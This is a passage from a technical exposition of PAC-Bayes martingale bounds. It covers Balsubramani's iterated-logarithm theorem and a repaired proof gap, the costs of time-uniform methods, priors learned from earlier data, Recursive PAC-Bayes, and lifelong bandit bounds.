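As the variance sum grows, $\lambda^*$ shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{V_t}$, apart from slowly varying factors. Near zero a normal density is flat, so the weight it puts between $\lambda^*/2$ and $2\lambda^*$ is proportional to $\lambda^*$. Its negative logarithm is then about $\frac12\log V_t$, the price in the Gaussian-mixture bound. A density with more weight near zero lowers the price. Balsubramani (2015), in *PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, uses

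$$f(\lambda)=\frac{1}{|\lambda|\,\bigl(\ln\frac1{|\lambda|}\bigr)^2},\qquad 0<|\lambda|\le e^{-2}.$$

This puts weight of order $1/\ln^2(1/\lambda^*)$ near $\lambda^*$, so the price is about $2\ln\ln(1/\lambda^*)$, an iterated logarithm of the variance sum.

The idea of averaging over $\lambda$ came from earlier work on a single martingale. A process stopped at a random round has a random variance, so no single $\lambda$ suits every outcome. A posterior chosen from the data causes the same difficulty because its KL divergence is also random. Balsubramani observed that averaging over $\lambda$ can handle both the random variance and the random KL divergence.

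The theorem reads as follows. Let $M_t(\theta)$ be martingales whose increments are at most $e^2$ in size. Fix the prior $\nu$ and an error probability $\delta<1$, and let

$$\lambda_0=\frac{1}{e^2(1+\sqrt{1/3})}\approx0.086.$$

For each posterior, define a starting round

$$\tau_0(\rho)=\min\Bigl\{s:\;2(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_s]\ge\frac{2}{\lambda_0^2}\Bigl(\ln\frac4\delta+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\Bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

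Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors $\rho$ and all $t\ge\tau_0(\rho)$ at once,

$$|\mathbb E_\rho[M_t]|\le2(e-2)\lambda_0\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]$$

and

$$|\mathbb E_\rho[M_t]|\le\sqrt{6(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]\Bigl(2\ln\ln\frac{3(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]}{|\mathbb E_\rho[M_t]|}+\ln\frac2\delta+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\Bigr)}.$$

The quantity being bounded also appears inside the double logarithm. If that quantity is at least 1, replacing it there with 1 gives an explicit but slightly looser bound.

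The theorem gives no bound before round $\tau_0(\rho)$. With $\delta=0.05$ and a KL divergence of 3, the variance sum must reach about 1,400 before the bound applies. Rewards between 0 and 1 have centred increments of at most 1, so an analyst can multiply the martingale by $e^2$ before applying the theorem. The original variance sum then needs to reach only about 26, which takes roughly 100 rounds if the variance is 1/4 per round.

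The law of the iterated logarithm for martingales makes the iterated logarithm unavoidable, but the constant is not the best possible. As the variance sum tends to infinity, the bound is about 2.1 times the size of the fluctuations. Balsubramani calls it a very significant improvement that the bound depends on $\ln\ln V_t$ instead of the grid theorem's $\ln\ln t$, but the numerical gain is small, and validity in all rounds is the larger advance. With a million rounds and a variance sum of 1,000, $\ln\ln V_t$ is 1.9 and $\ln\ln t$ is 2.6.

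### A gap in the proof and its repair

The proof rests on a lemma about a stopping time $\tau$ and a scale parameter with $|\lambda|\le e^{-2}$. For each posterior $\rho$ it states

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\exp\bigl(\lambda\,\mathbb E_\rho[M_\tau]-(e-2)\lambda^2\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_\tau]\bigr)\Bigr]\le e^{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)}.$$

This is correct for a posterior fixed before the data arrive. Balsubramani then defines $\tau$ as the first round when some posterior violates the theorem, and applies the lemma to that posterior. But the violating posterior depends on the random outcome, while the lemma's expectation averages over all outcomes with $\rho$ held fixed. The proof takes this step twice, once for each of the theorem's two inequalities.

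Jensen's inequality shows that the step is invalid. For a fixed $\rho$, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so the left-hand side of the lemma is at most 1 and the factor $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is unnecessary. If we could apply the lemma to a posterior that depends on the outcome, we could also apply this stronger version, and the KL divergence would disappear from the theorem. The largest of a million independent martingales would then satisfy the same bound as a single one, which is false.

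The lottery in the previous section had the same problem, and the same solution works here: take the supremum over posteriors inside the expectation. We average over hypotheses and scale parameters together:

$$\bar L_t=\int f(\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\nu}\Bigl[\exp\bigl(\lambda M_t(\theta)-(e-2)\lambda^2V_t(\theta)\bigr)\Bigr]d\lambda.$$

This is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, it stays below $2/\delta$ in all rounds. For every outcome, every $\lambda$ and every $\rho$, the change-of-measure formula bounds the inner expectation from below. Hence, for all rounds and posteriors at once,

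$$\int f(\lambda)\exp\bigl(\lambda\,\mathbb E_\rho[M_t]-(e-2)\lambda^2\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]\bigr)\,d\lambda\le\frac2\delta\,e^{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)}.$$

What remains is calculus, with no further probability. Write $m=|\mathbb E_\rho[M_t]|$ and $u=2(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]$, and assume $m>0$, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. The density is symmetric, so we may take $\mathbb E_\rho[M_t]=m$. The exponent is then $\lambda m-\lambda^2u/2$, which peaks at $\lambda=m/u$ with the value $m^2/(2u)$. Between

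$$a=\bigl(1-\sqrt{1/3}\bigr)\frac mu\quad\text{and}\quad b=\bigl(1+\sqrt{1/3}\bigr)\frac mu$$

it is at least two thirds of that peak. If $b\le e^{-2}$, the weight of this interval is

$$\int_a^bf(\lambda)\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{\ln(1/b)}-\frac1{\ln(1/a)}=\frac{\ln(b/a)}{\ln(1/a)\,\ln(1/b)}.$$

The numerator is about 1.32. The product in the denominator is at most the square of the average of its two factors, and that average is $\ln(1/\sqrt{ab})=\ln(\sqrt{3/2}\,u/m)$. Therefore

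$$\frac{m^2}{3u}\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln\frac2\delta+2\ln\ln\frac{\sqrt6\,(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]}{m}.$$

Multiplying by $3u=6(e-2)\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_t]$ and taking the square root gives the theorem's second inequality, with $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ in place of 3.

The condition $b\le e^{-2}$ is the same as $m\le\lambda_0u$, the theorem's first inequality. To prove it, we give $\lambda_0$ and $-\lambda_0$ weight 1/2 each and use the other half of $\delta$. Ville's inequality and the change-of-measure formula then yield

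$$\lambda_0m\le\frac{\lambda_0^2u}{2}+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln\frac4\delta.$$

From round $\tau_0(\rho)$ onwards, the last two terms sum to at most $\lambda_0^2u/2$, so $m\le\lambda_0u$. The theorem is therefore true as printed. With its own threshold carried through, the original argument would give 4.73 where the theorem has 3.

Flynn and colleagues restate the theorem in their survey. Chugg and colleagues list it among the results related to their framework and describe its choice of $\lambda$, but do not mention the gap. Their corresponding corollary uses the supremum correctly but keeps $\lambda$ fixed, so it does not yield the iterated logarithm by itself.

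### Changing the scale parameter over time

Chugg and colleagues use stitching to change the scale parameter from one epoch to the next. In the epoch from round $2^k$ to round $2^{k+1}$ they use an error probability of $\delta/\ell_k$, where $\ell_k=(k+1)^2\pi^2/6$, and for $\sigma=1$ the value

$$\lambda_k=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(\ell_k/\delta)}{2^{k+1/2}}}.$$

Up to constants, the resulting bound on the average error is

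$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\log t+\log(1/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)}{\sqrt{t\,(\log\log t+\log(1/\delta))}}.$$

The first term has the best possible rate. But $\lambda_k$ depends only on the round, so the KL divergence enters the second term linearly instead of under a square root. An analyst who expects large divergences can use a small grid of $\lambda$ values within each epoch.

Alternatively, $\lambda$ can change every round, as long as the history determines each $\lambda_i$ before the observation arrives. The supermartingale then controls the weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_i\xi_i(\theta)$. If each hypothesis's expected loss is the same in every round, dividing by the total weight $\Lambda_t=\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_t$ bounds it with a penalty of

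$$\frac{1}{\Lambda_t}\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac1\delta+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\bigl(\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_t^2\bigr)\Bigr).$$

With $\lambda_i$ of order $1/\sqrt{i\log i}$, the penalty shrinks like $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ up to iterated logarithms, and it again grows linearly with the KL divergence. If the expected loss drifts, this approach bounds an average that weights early rounds more heavily, so Chugg and colleagues recommend stitching.

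### How much the remedies cost

The table gives bounds on the average error for sub-Gaussian increments with $\sigma=1/2$ and $\delta=0.05$, calculated from the formulas above. After 10,000 rounds the variance sum is $H_t=2{,}500$.

| Method | 10,000 rounds, KL = 3 | 10,000 rounds, KL = 30 | 1,000,000 rounds, KL = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal tuning, valid in one round only | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.0017 |
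| One $\lambda$, tuned for the first column | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.0087 |
| Gaussian mixture, $\gamma^2=0.01$ | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.0022 |
| Grid of powers of two | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.0023 |
| Stitching over epochs | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.0025 |
| Union bound over rounds, ideal tuning in each | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.0041 |

The Gaussian mixture is about 15% wider than the ideal in the first column, partly because it covers both directions, while the other rows cover only one. The union bound over rounds would need about three times as many rounds to reach the same precision, even under the table's favorable assumption that the analyst guessed $\lambda_t$ perfectly. With its published constants and both directions covered, the union bound gives 0.042 in the first column.

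Balsubramani's theorem, applied after multiplying the martingale by $e^2$, gives 0.033 in the first column. Its iterated logarithm grows more slowly than the Gaussian mixture's logarithm, but its leading constant is more than twice as large. With a KL divergence of 3 and equal variance sums, it becomes tighter than the Gaussian mixture bound only when the variance sum reaches about $10^{21}$. No bandit algorithm will run that long, so the better rate is no reason to prefer Balsubramani's bound.

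### Small and unknown variances

The table uses the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have. If the loss is 1 only one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, the variance sum after 10,000 rounds is 99. The Gaussian mixture still gives 0.020 if the analyst knows only the range of the losses, while Balsubramani's theorem gives 0.006. In this case, adapting to the variance matters much more than choosing between a logarithm and an iterated logarithm.

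However, $V_t(\theta)$ is a sum of conditional variances, which the learner does not observe. Seldin and colleagues point out that any upper bound on $V_t(\theta)$ can replace it, even one computed from the data, because the PAC-Bayes bound holds simultaneously for every $\lambda$ in the grid. With importance weighting, for example, the learner can compute such an upper bound from the probabilities with which it chose its actions.

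Observed squares offer another way out. For a loss $x$ between 0 and 1 and $0\le\lambda<1$,

$$\exp\bigl(-\lambda x-\psi(\lambda)x^2\bigr)\le1-\lambda x,\qquad\psi(\lambda)=-\log(1-\lambda)-\lambda.$$

If the loss has conditional mean $\mu$, the right-hand side has conditional mean $1-\lambda\mu\le e^{-\lambda\mu}$, which gives the one-step check for a supermartingale. Chugg and colleagues use this inequality, which goes back to work by Fan and co-authors and by Mhammedi and co-authors, to bound the average conditional loss by the average observed loss plus

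$$\frac{\psi(\lambda)}{\lambda t}\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb E_\rho[f_i(Z_i,\theta)^2]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}.$$

The learner can compute every term in the bound. If 100 of the 10,000 losses are 1 and the rest are 0, the penalty is about 0.004 with the best $\lambda$ and about 0.005 with the grid of powers of two. Because the bound uses uncentred squares, it helps when losses are small, but low variance alone is not enough. For example, a loss that always equals 0.9 has zero variance, but its mean square is 0.81.

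## Priors learned from earlier data

Suppose 1,000 hypotheses each err independently with probability 1/2 on every trial. After 100 trials, the luckiest has made 35 errors or fewer with probability 83%. If it has made exactly 35, and an analyst puts all the prior and posterior weight on it after seeing these results, the KL divergence is zero. With $\delta=0.05$ and the best $\lambda$ for round 100, the bound for losses between 0 and 1 adds 0.122 to the observed error rate. The resulting bound is below 0.48, but the true error rate is 0.5. The bound fails in this way whenever the luckiest hypothesis makes at most 37 errors, which happens in 99.8% of runs. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence is $\log1000\approx6.9$, which gives a valid bound of about 0.57.

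The proof of the master theorem breaks at the exchange of expectations,

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_\theta\nu(\theta)e^{U_t(\theta)}\Bigr]=\sum_\theta\nu(\theta)\,\mathbb E\bigl[e^{U_t(\theta)}\bigr]\le1,$$

which requires the weights $\nu(\theta)$ to be constants. The analyst's prior instead puts weight 1 on whichever hypothesis has the largest $e^{U_t(\theta)}$. With 35 errors this value is about 77, far above the threshold of 20 in Ville's inequality, although the expected value for each fixed hypothesis is at most 1.

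Many current bounds require the prior to be independent of the data that enter the bound. For example, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a binary KL bound for all sample sizes and all posteriors, but only under this condition. A learner that runs for a long time can meet the condition and still learn its prior if it uses separate data for the prior and the bound.

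### Starting the bound after the prior

Write $U_t(\theta)=u_1(\theta)+\dots+u_t(\theta)$ with $\mathbb E[e^{u_i(\theta)}\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\le1$. For losses between 0 and 1, $u_i=\lambda\Delta_i-\lambda^2/8$, where $\Delta_i$ is the conditional expected loss minus the observed loss. Let the history before round $s$ determine the prior $\nu$, and start the average at round $s$:

$$\bar L_{s,t}=\sum_\theta\nu(\theta)\exp\bigl(u_s(\theta)+\dots+u_t(\theta)\bigr).$$

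Given $\mathcal F_{s-1}$, the weights are constants, so $\bar L_{s,t}$ is a supermartingale that starts at 1. Ville's inequality and the change-of-measure formula then apply as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t\ge s$ and all posteriors $\rho$,

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}\bigl[u_s(\theta)+\dots+u_t(\theta)\bigr]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac1\delta.$$

In the example, the analyst may put the prior on the hypothesis that was luckiest in the first 100 trials if the bound uses only later trials. That hypothesis will err about 50 times in the next 100, which gives a bound of 0.62. A uniform prior gives a bound of about 0.58 for the same hypothesis. Its KL divergence is 6.9, but the bound uses all 200 trials, twice as much data.

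### Changing the prior repeatedly

Chugg and colleagues proposed a theorem for learners that change their prior many times. It replaces the prior at each change but keeps the data from round 1 in $U_t$. After $k$ changes, with current prior $\nu_k$, it states that

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}[U_t(\theta)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_k)+\log\frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{\delta}$$

for all rounds and posteriors, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

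The theorem is false as printed. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (Li and Chen, 2026) gives a counterexample that amounts to a lottery with 256 tickets at one euro each. A random winning ticket pays 255.745 euros and every other ticket pays a tenth of a cent, so each ticket is a fair bet. After the draw, we move the prior and the posterior to the winning ticket, so the KL divergence is zero. With $\delta=0.05$ and one change of prior, the theorem implies that this ticket is worth at most $6/0.05=120$ euros with probability at least 95%, but it is always worth 255.745 euros. With enough tickets, the winning payout exceeds any other limit that depends only on $\delta$ and the number of changes.

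The example with 1,000 hypotheses also contradicts the theorem. If the analyst moves the prior to the luckiest hypothesis after round 100, with $\lambda$ tuned for that round and this boundary, the bound as printed fails at round 101 in 47% of runs.

Chugg and colleagues correctly prove that the process for each fixed hypothesis has an expected value of at most 1 when the prior changes. They then assume that the average of these processes under the new prior also has an expected value of at most 1, even though the learner used the processes' observed values to choose that prior. Li and Chen prove that, for $m$ hypotheses, the expected value of this average can be as large as $m$, but no larger.

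Restarting the processes at each change repairs the theorem. Let change $k$ take place at the end of round $T_k$, where $T_k$ is a stopping time and $T_0=0$, and let the history up to that point determine $\nu_k$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every change $k$ that occurs, all $t\ge T_k$ and all $\rho$,

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}\bigl[U_t(\theta)-U_{T_k}(\theta)\bigr]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_k)+\log\frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{\delta}.$$

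To prove this, we condition on the history at $T_k$. The argument for a single start then shows that the bound with prior $\nu_k$ fails with probability at most $\delta/((k+1)(k+2))$. These shares sum to $\delta$, as they did for the infinite grid of scale parameters.

Changing the prior once adds $\log6\approx1.8$ to the $\log(1/\delta)$ term, ten changes add 4.9 and a hundred add 9.2. If the analyst fixes the number of changes $N$ in advance, splitting $\delta$ equally among the $N+1$ priors reduces the added term to $\log(N+1)$. Chugg and colleagues give $\log N$ for this case, which leaves out the initial prior.

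The bounds for earlier priors remain valid after the prior changes, so the learner can use whichever bound is smallest at any time. It can also choose a new $\lambda$ each time it changes the prior. This suits a bandit learner that redeploys its policy in batches, since it can start each deployment with a prior centred on the previous policy.

### Keeping the old data and paying for it

Li and Chen also give a bound that keeps the data from before the change. Let

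$$S_k=\sum_\theta\nu_k(\theta)e^{U_{T_k}(\theta)}$$

be the value of the new average at the moment of the change. Dividing the average by $S_k$ makes it start at 1, so the printed theorem becomes correct if $\log S_k$ is added to its right-hand side. For the 256-ticket lottery, this raises the limit from 120 to about 30,700 euros.

This bound is the same as a restart with a different prior. Define $\tilde\nu_k(\theta)=\nu_k(\theta)e^{U_{T_k}(\theta)}/S_k$, which gives more weight to hypotheses whose processes have grown. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

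$$\mathbb E_\rho[U_t]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_k)-\log S_k=\mathbb E_\rho[U_t-U_{T_k}]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\tilde\nu_k).$$

The old data can therefore improve the prior, but they cannot also count as fresh evidence.

Li and Chen illustrate the choice with a test of whether a coin is fair, against the alternatives that heads has probability 0.3 or 0.7. After 40 tosses, a rule fixed in advance gives prior weight 0.6 to the alternative that fits those tosses better and 0.4 to the other. The table shows the resulting evidence against a fair coin. The test rejects fairness when this value is above 120.

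| Heads in first 40 tosses | Heads afterwards | Old data kept, start paid for | Restart | Fixed uniform prior, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 42 of 60 | 139.2 | 83.6 | 63.2 |
| 24 | 27 of 90 | 1.3 | 658.0 | 0.9 |
| 28 | 28 of 40 | 26.9 | 16.1 | 361.2 |

Each method does better in one case. Keeping the earlier data helps when the later tosses agree with it and hurts when they point the other way. In the third row, the first 40 tosses provide evidence against fairness, but only the method with a fixed prior can use that evidence.

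### When a learned prior is worth its data

Suppose one hypothesis errs 10% of the time and all others err half the time. After 100 rounds, the hypothesis with the fewest errors is almost certainly the one with the 10% error rate. The table gives the penalty after 1,000 rounds for a posterior concentrated on that hypothesis, with $\delta=0.05$ and the best $\lambda$ for each entry. The last three rows include the added penalty for changing the prior once.

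| Prior | 10 hypotheses | 1,000 hypotheses | 1,000,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, data from all rounds | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| On the leader after 100 rounds | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| On the leader after 500 rounds | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| On the leader after 900 rounds | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 |

A learned prior doesn't help with ten hypotheses because the KL divergence is too small, but with a million the learner can use half its data to choose the prior and still get a tighter bound. Waiting until round 900 to choose the prior is too late in every column, even though the learner has the most data to base it on by then.

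Putting all the prior weight on one hypothesis is risky because the KL divergence is infinite if the posterior later puts any weight elsewhere. Suppose the prior instead puts half its weight on that hypothesis and spreads the other half uniformly. The KL divergence is then at most $\log2\approx0.69$ if the posterior stays on that hypothesis, and at most $\log2$ more than under a uniform prior if it moves.

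### A new prior in every round

A learner could also change its prior in every round. If the bound restarted with each change, it would cover only one observation at a time. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, instead combine the rounds into one bound, with a separate prior and posterior for each round.

Let $\nu_i$ be a predictable prior for round $i$, so that the history before that round determines it. For losses between 0 and 1, define

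$$B_i=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\nu_i}\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\lambda\Delta_i(\theta)-\frac{\lambda^2}{8}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Given the history, $B_i$ has an expected value of at most 1, by Hoeffding's lemma. The product $B_1B_2\cdots B_t$ is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality it stays below $1/\delta$ in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The change-of-measure formula, applied separately to each factor, gives

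$$\log B_i\ge\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\rho_i}[\Delta_i(\theta)]-\frac{\lambda^2}{8}-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\,\|\,\nu_i).$$

Adding up the rounds yields, for all $t$ and all sequences of posteriors $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb E_{\rho_i}[\mu_i(\theta)]\le\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb E_{\rho_i}[f_i(Z_i,\theta)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^t\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\,\|\,\nu_i)+\log\frac1\delta\Bigr)+\frac{\lambda t}{8},$$

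where $f_i(Z_i,\theta)$ is the observed loss and $\mu_i(\theta)$ its conditional expectation. Haddouche and Guedj prove this for a horizon fixed in advance, with $\lambda t/2$ in place of $\lambda t/8$. Analyses of linear bandits use a similar product, with mixtures that adapt to the history.

Here the KL divergences of all rounds add up, whereas the master theorem contains only the divergence between the current posterior and the original prior. These divergences are zero if the learner plays $\rho_i=\nu_i$, the distribution it chose before seeing the loss in round $i$. The average penalty after 1,000 rounds is then 0.039 for $\delta=0.05$ and the best $\lambda$, or 0.077 with Haddouche and Guedj's constant. This penalty does not depend on the number of hypotheses, because choosing the distribution before seeing the loss leaves no selection to correct for.

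If the posterior $\rho_i$ also uses the loss from round $i$, the bound suggests how to compute it. Minimising the observed loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\,\|\,\nu_i)/\lambda$ gives

$$\rho_i(\theta)\propto\nu_i(\theta)e^{-\lambda f_i(Z_i,\theta)}.$$

When each posterior serves as the next prior, $m$ such updates produce the same Gibbs posterior as one update on all $m$ losses. Haddouche and Guedj also show that, for normal distributions with a fixed covariance matrix, a linear approximation turns the update into online gradient descent with step size $\lambda$. In this case, each update changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\lambda^2/8$, so $t$ updates add at most another $\lambda t/8$ to the bound.

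The online bound and the master theorem limit different quantities. Suppose a learner plays a hypothesis with an error rate of 0.5 for 500 rounds, then one with an error rate of 0.1 for another 500. The master theorem, applied to the current posterior, limits the second hypothesis's average risk over all 1,000 rounds, which is 0.1. The online bound limits the average risk of the hypotheses the learner played, which is 0.3. The master theorem is therefore the one to use for certifying the final hypothesis, while the online bound is useful for bounding the learner's total loss.

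When the data are independent and identically distributed, the average risk of the sequence of $t$ distributions equals the risk of a predictor that picks one of them at random and draws a hypothesis from it. Using this predictor requires storing the whole sequence, and early distributions that performed badly still raise its risk.

### Sample splitting and Recursive PAC-Bayes

In supervised learning, researchers have long learned priors by splitting the sample. Ambroladze and co-authors proposed constructing the prior from one part and computing the bound on the other. As with a restart, this lowers the KL divergence but also the sample size. The method also treats a prior learned from ten observations the same as one learned from ten thousand. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a leak, because each change of prior discards information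 about how much data supported the old one.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to retain this information. Let $L(\rho)$ be the expected loss of a hypothesis drawn from $\rho$. Split the sample into $S_1$ and $S_2$, learn a prior $\nu_1$ from $S_1$, and fix a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 without using $S_2$. Then

$$L(\rho)=\bigl[L(\rho)-\gamma L(\nu_1)\bigr]+\gamma L(\nu_1).$$

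In the last term, $\nu_1$ acts as a posterior relative to an uninformed prior $\nu_0$. A posterior may depend on the data, so the analyst can bound $L(\nu_1)$ using the whole sample, including $S_1$. In the bracket, $\nu_1$ acts as a prior, so the analyst can use only $S_2$. The bracket is the excess loss of $\rho$ over a scaled-down loss of $\nu_1$. If $\rho$ and $\nu_1$ tend to err on the same observations, this excess loss varies less than the loss itself and is easier to bound.

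The procedure can be repeated with a sample split into $T$ parts. Each distribution $\nu_t$ depends on the first $t$ parts and serves as the prior for the next step. The bounds follow the recursion

$$\mathrm{Bound}(\nu_t)=\mathrm{ExcessBound}_t+\gamma_t\,\mathrm{Bound}(\nu_{t-1}).$$

The excess bound in step $t$ uses parts $t$ to $T$, none of which influenced $\nu_{t-1}$. Each of the $T$ bounds receives an error probability of $\delta/T$.

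Applying the binary KL bound directly to the rescaled excess loss would ignore its lower variance, so Wu and colleagues need a special bound. With $\gamma=1/2$ and losses of 0 or 1, the excess loss can be $-1/2$, 0, 1/2 or 1. It therefore equals $-1/2$ plus half the number of thresholds among 0, 1/2 and 1 that it reaches. Each threshold defines a variable that is 1 if the excess loss reaches it and 0 otherwise, and the binary KL bound is well suited to such variables.

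Wu and colleagues tested the method with neural networks whose weights are drawn at random from normal distributions. They used MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. Each has 60,000 training images. The recursive method used $\gamma=1/2$ throughout, and the last part of each split contained half the data.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
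|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| The same, with excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 parts | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

The third row shows results for a method from Mhammedi and co-authors, which measures the excess loss against one fixed classifier trained on the first half of the data. It gives a much better bound than recursion with two parts. The recursive method needs more steps because its first bound is poor. With eight parts on MNIST, the first bound is 0.612, but it is halved seven times and contributes only 0.005 to the final bound. The KL divergence per observation also falls, from 0.031 in the second step to 0.0006 in the last. All the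 error rates are high for MNIST, where ordinary neural networks misclassify about 1% of images, so the table compares methods under one training procedure and does not show how good such bounds can get.

The theorem assumes independent observations and a sample size known in advance, and Wu and colleagues leave sequentially arriving data to future work. If the expected loss drifted, the decomposition would fail, because $L(\nu_1)$ in the bracket would refer to later rounds than $L(\nu_1)$ in the last term. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) states the recursion for general losses, with any valid PAC-Bayes bounds as its components, and applies it to reinforcement learning.

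### Priors carried from task to task

A learner that faces many related tasks can learn its prior from earlier tasks and use all of the new task's data to compute the bound. For example, a hospital that has compared flu treatments against several strains might start each new comparison with the treatments that worked before. *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013) was an early analysis of this setting for supervised learning.

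These analyses add a second level of distributions. The analyst fixes a hyperprior $\mathcal P$, a distribution over priors, before the first task. After seeing some tasks, the learner adopts a hyperposterior $\mathcal Q$, which is also a distribution over priors. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) explains that sharing a data-dependent prior among all tasks adds only one term, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)$. Suppose the same one of 1,000 hypotheses is best in each of 100 tasks. With a separate uniform prior for each task, the KL divergences sum to about 691. With a uniform hyperprior over the 1,000 point masses, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)=\log1000\approx6.9$ is counted once, and the divergences within the tasks are zero.

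In *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) proved the first bounds of this kind for bandit tasks. The learner faces $n$ tasks of $m$ rounds each, drawn independently from a fixed distribution over bandit problems. A prior here is a distribution over arms, which a fixed algorithm updates after every round. The results are lower bounds on $V(\mathcal Q)$, the average expected reward in a new task when the learner draws its prior from $\mathcal Q$.

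The estimate $\hat V(\mathcal Q)$ comes from importance weighting, which divides each observed reward by the probability of the chosen arm. In one version, Flynn and colleagues cap the resulting weights at $1+\tau$. This can only lower the estimate on average, so a lower bound remains valid. With $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the average divergence between the task posteriors and their priors, the bound reads

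$$\begin{aligned}V(\mathcal Q)\ge{}&\hat V(\mathcal Q)-\Bigl(\frac1{\lambda_1}+\frac1{n\lambda_2}\Bigr)\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_2}-\frac{\lambda_1}{8n}-\frac{\lambda_2(1+\tau)^2}{8m}\\&-\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\lambda_1}-\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{n\lambda_2}-c_n.\end{aligned}$$

When $\lambda_1$ is of order $\sqrt n$ and $\lambda_2$ is of order $\sqrt m$, the bound's hyperposterior term goes to zero as the number of tasks grows, but the term for adapting within a task shrinks only if the tasks become longer.

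The term $c_n$ arises because the data from earlier tasks influence how the learner acts in later ones. It cannot be computed from the data, and Flynn and colleagues set it to zero when they report values of the bound. They also assume that, for any given prior, the expected reward does not fall from one task to the next. This is plausible if the learner keeps improving how it collects data, but it does not follow from the theorem.

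In the experiments, each task had 20 rounds and rewards of 0 or 1, and the learner saw up to 100 tasks. In the first environment, two of the ten arms had a mean reward of 0.8 and the others had a mean of 0.2. Learners that maximised the capped bound by variational inference, which searches among normal hyperposteriors, reached average rewards of 0.788 to 0.798. A simple baseline that set each new prior to the average of all past posteriors reached 0.779. The advantage was larger in a harder environment with 20 arms, where these learners averaged 0.703 to 0.715 and the baseline averaged 0.626.

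The bounds were much weaker as guarantees. A version based on the variance of uncapped weights was below zero in every experiment. The capped version reached at most 0.238 in the first environment, where picking arms at random would earn 0.32. Its highest value in any experiment was 0.339, in the harder environment with a hyperprior that favoured the best arm, where random picking would earn 0.35.

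The settings that earned the most reward also made the bound too loose to be useful. With these settings, $\lambda_1=50\sqrt n$ and $\lambda_2=10\sqrt m$, the terms $\lambda_1/8n$ and $\lambda_2(1+\tau)^2/8m$ alone sum to 0.96 after 100 tasks with $\tau=0.1$. Flynn and colleagues' results therefore support using the bound as a training objective, although its values guarantee very little.

A learner may also have several candidate priors from earlier tasks. *Information on trajectories* gives an identity for combining them geometrically. If $\nu_\alpha(\theta)$ is proportional to $\prod_w\nu_w(\theta)^{\alpha_w}$, with weights $\alpha_w$ that sum to 1, then

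$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)=\sum_w\alpha_w\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu_w)-\log\frac{1}{\sum_\theta\prod_w\nu_w(\theta)^{\alpha_w}}.$$

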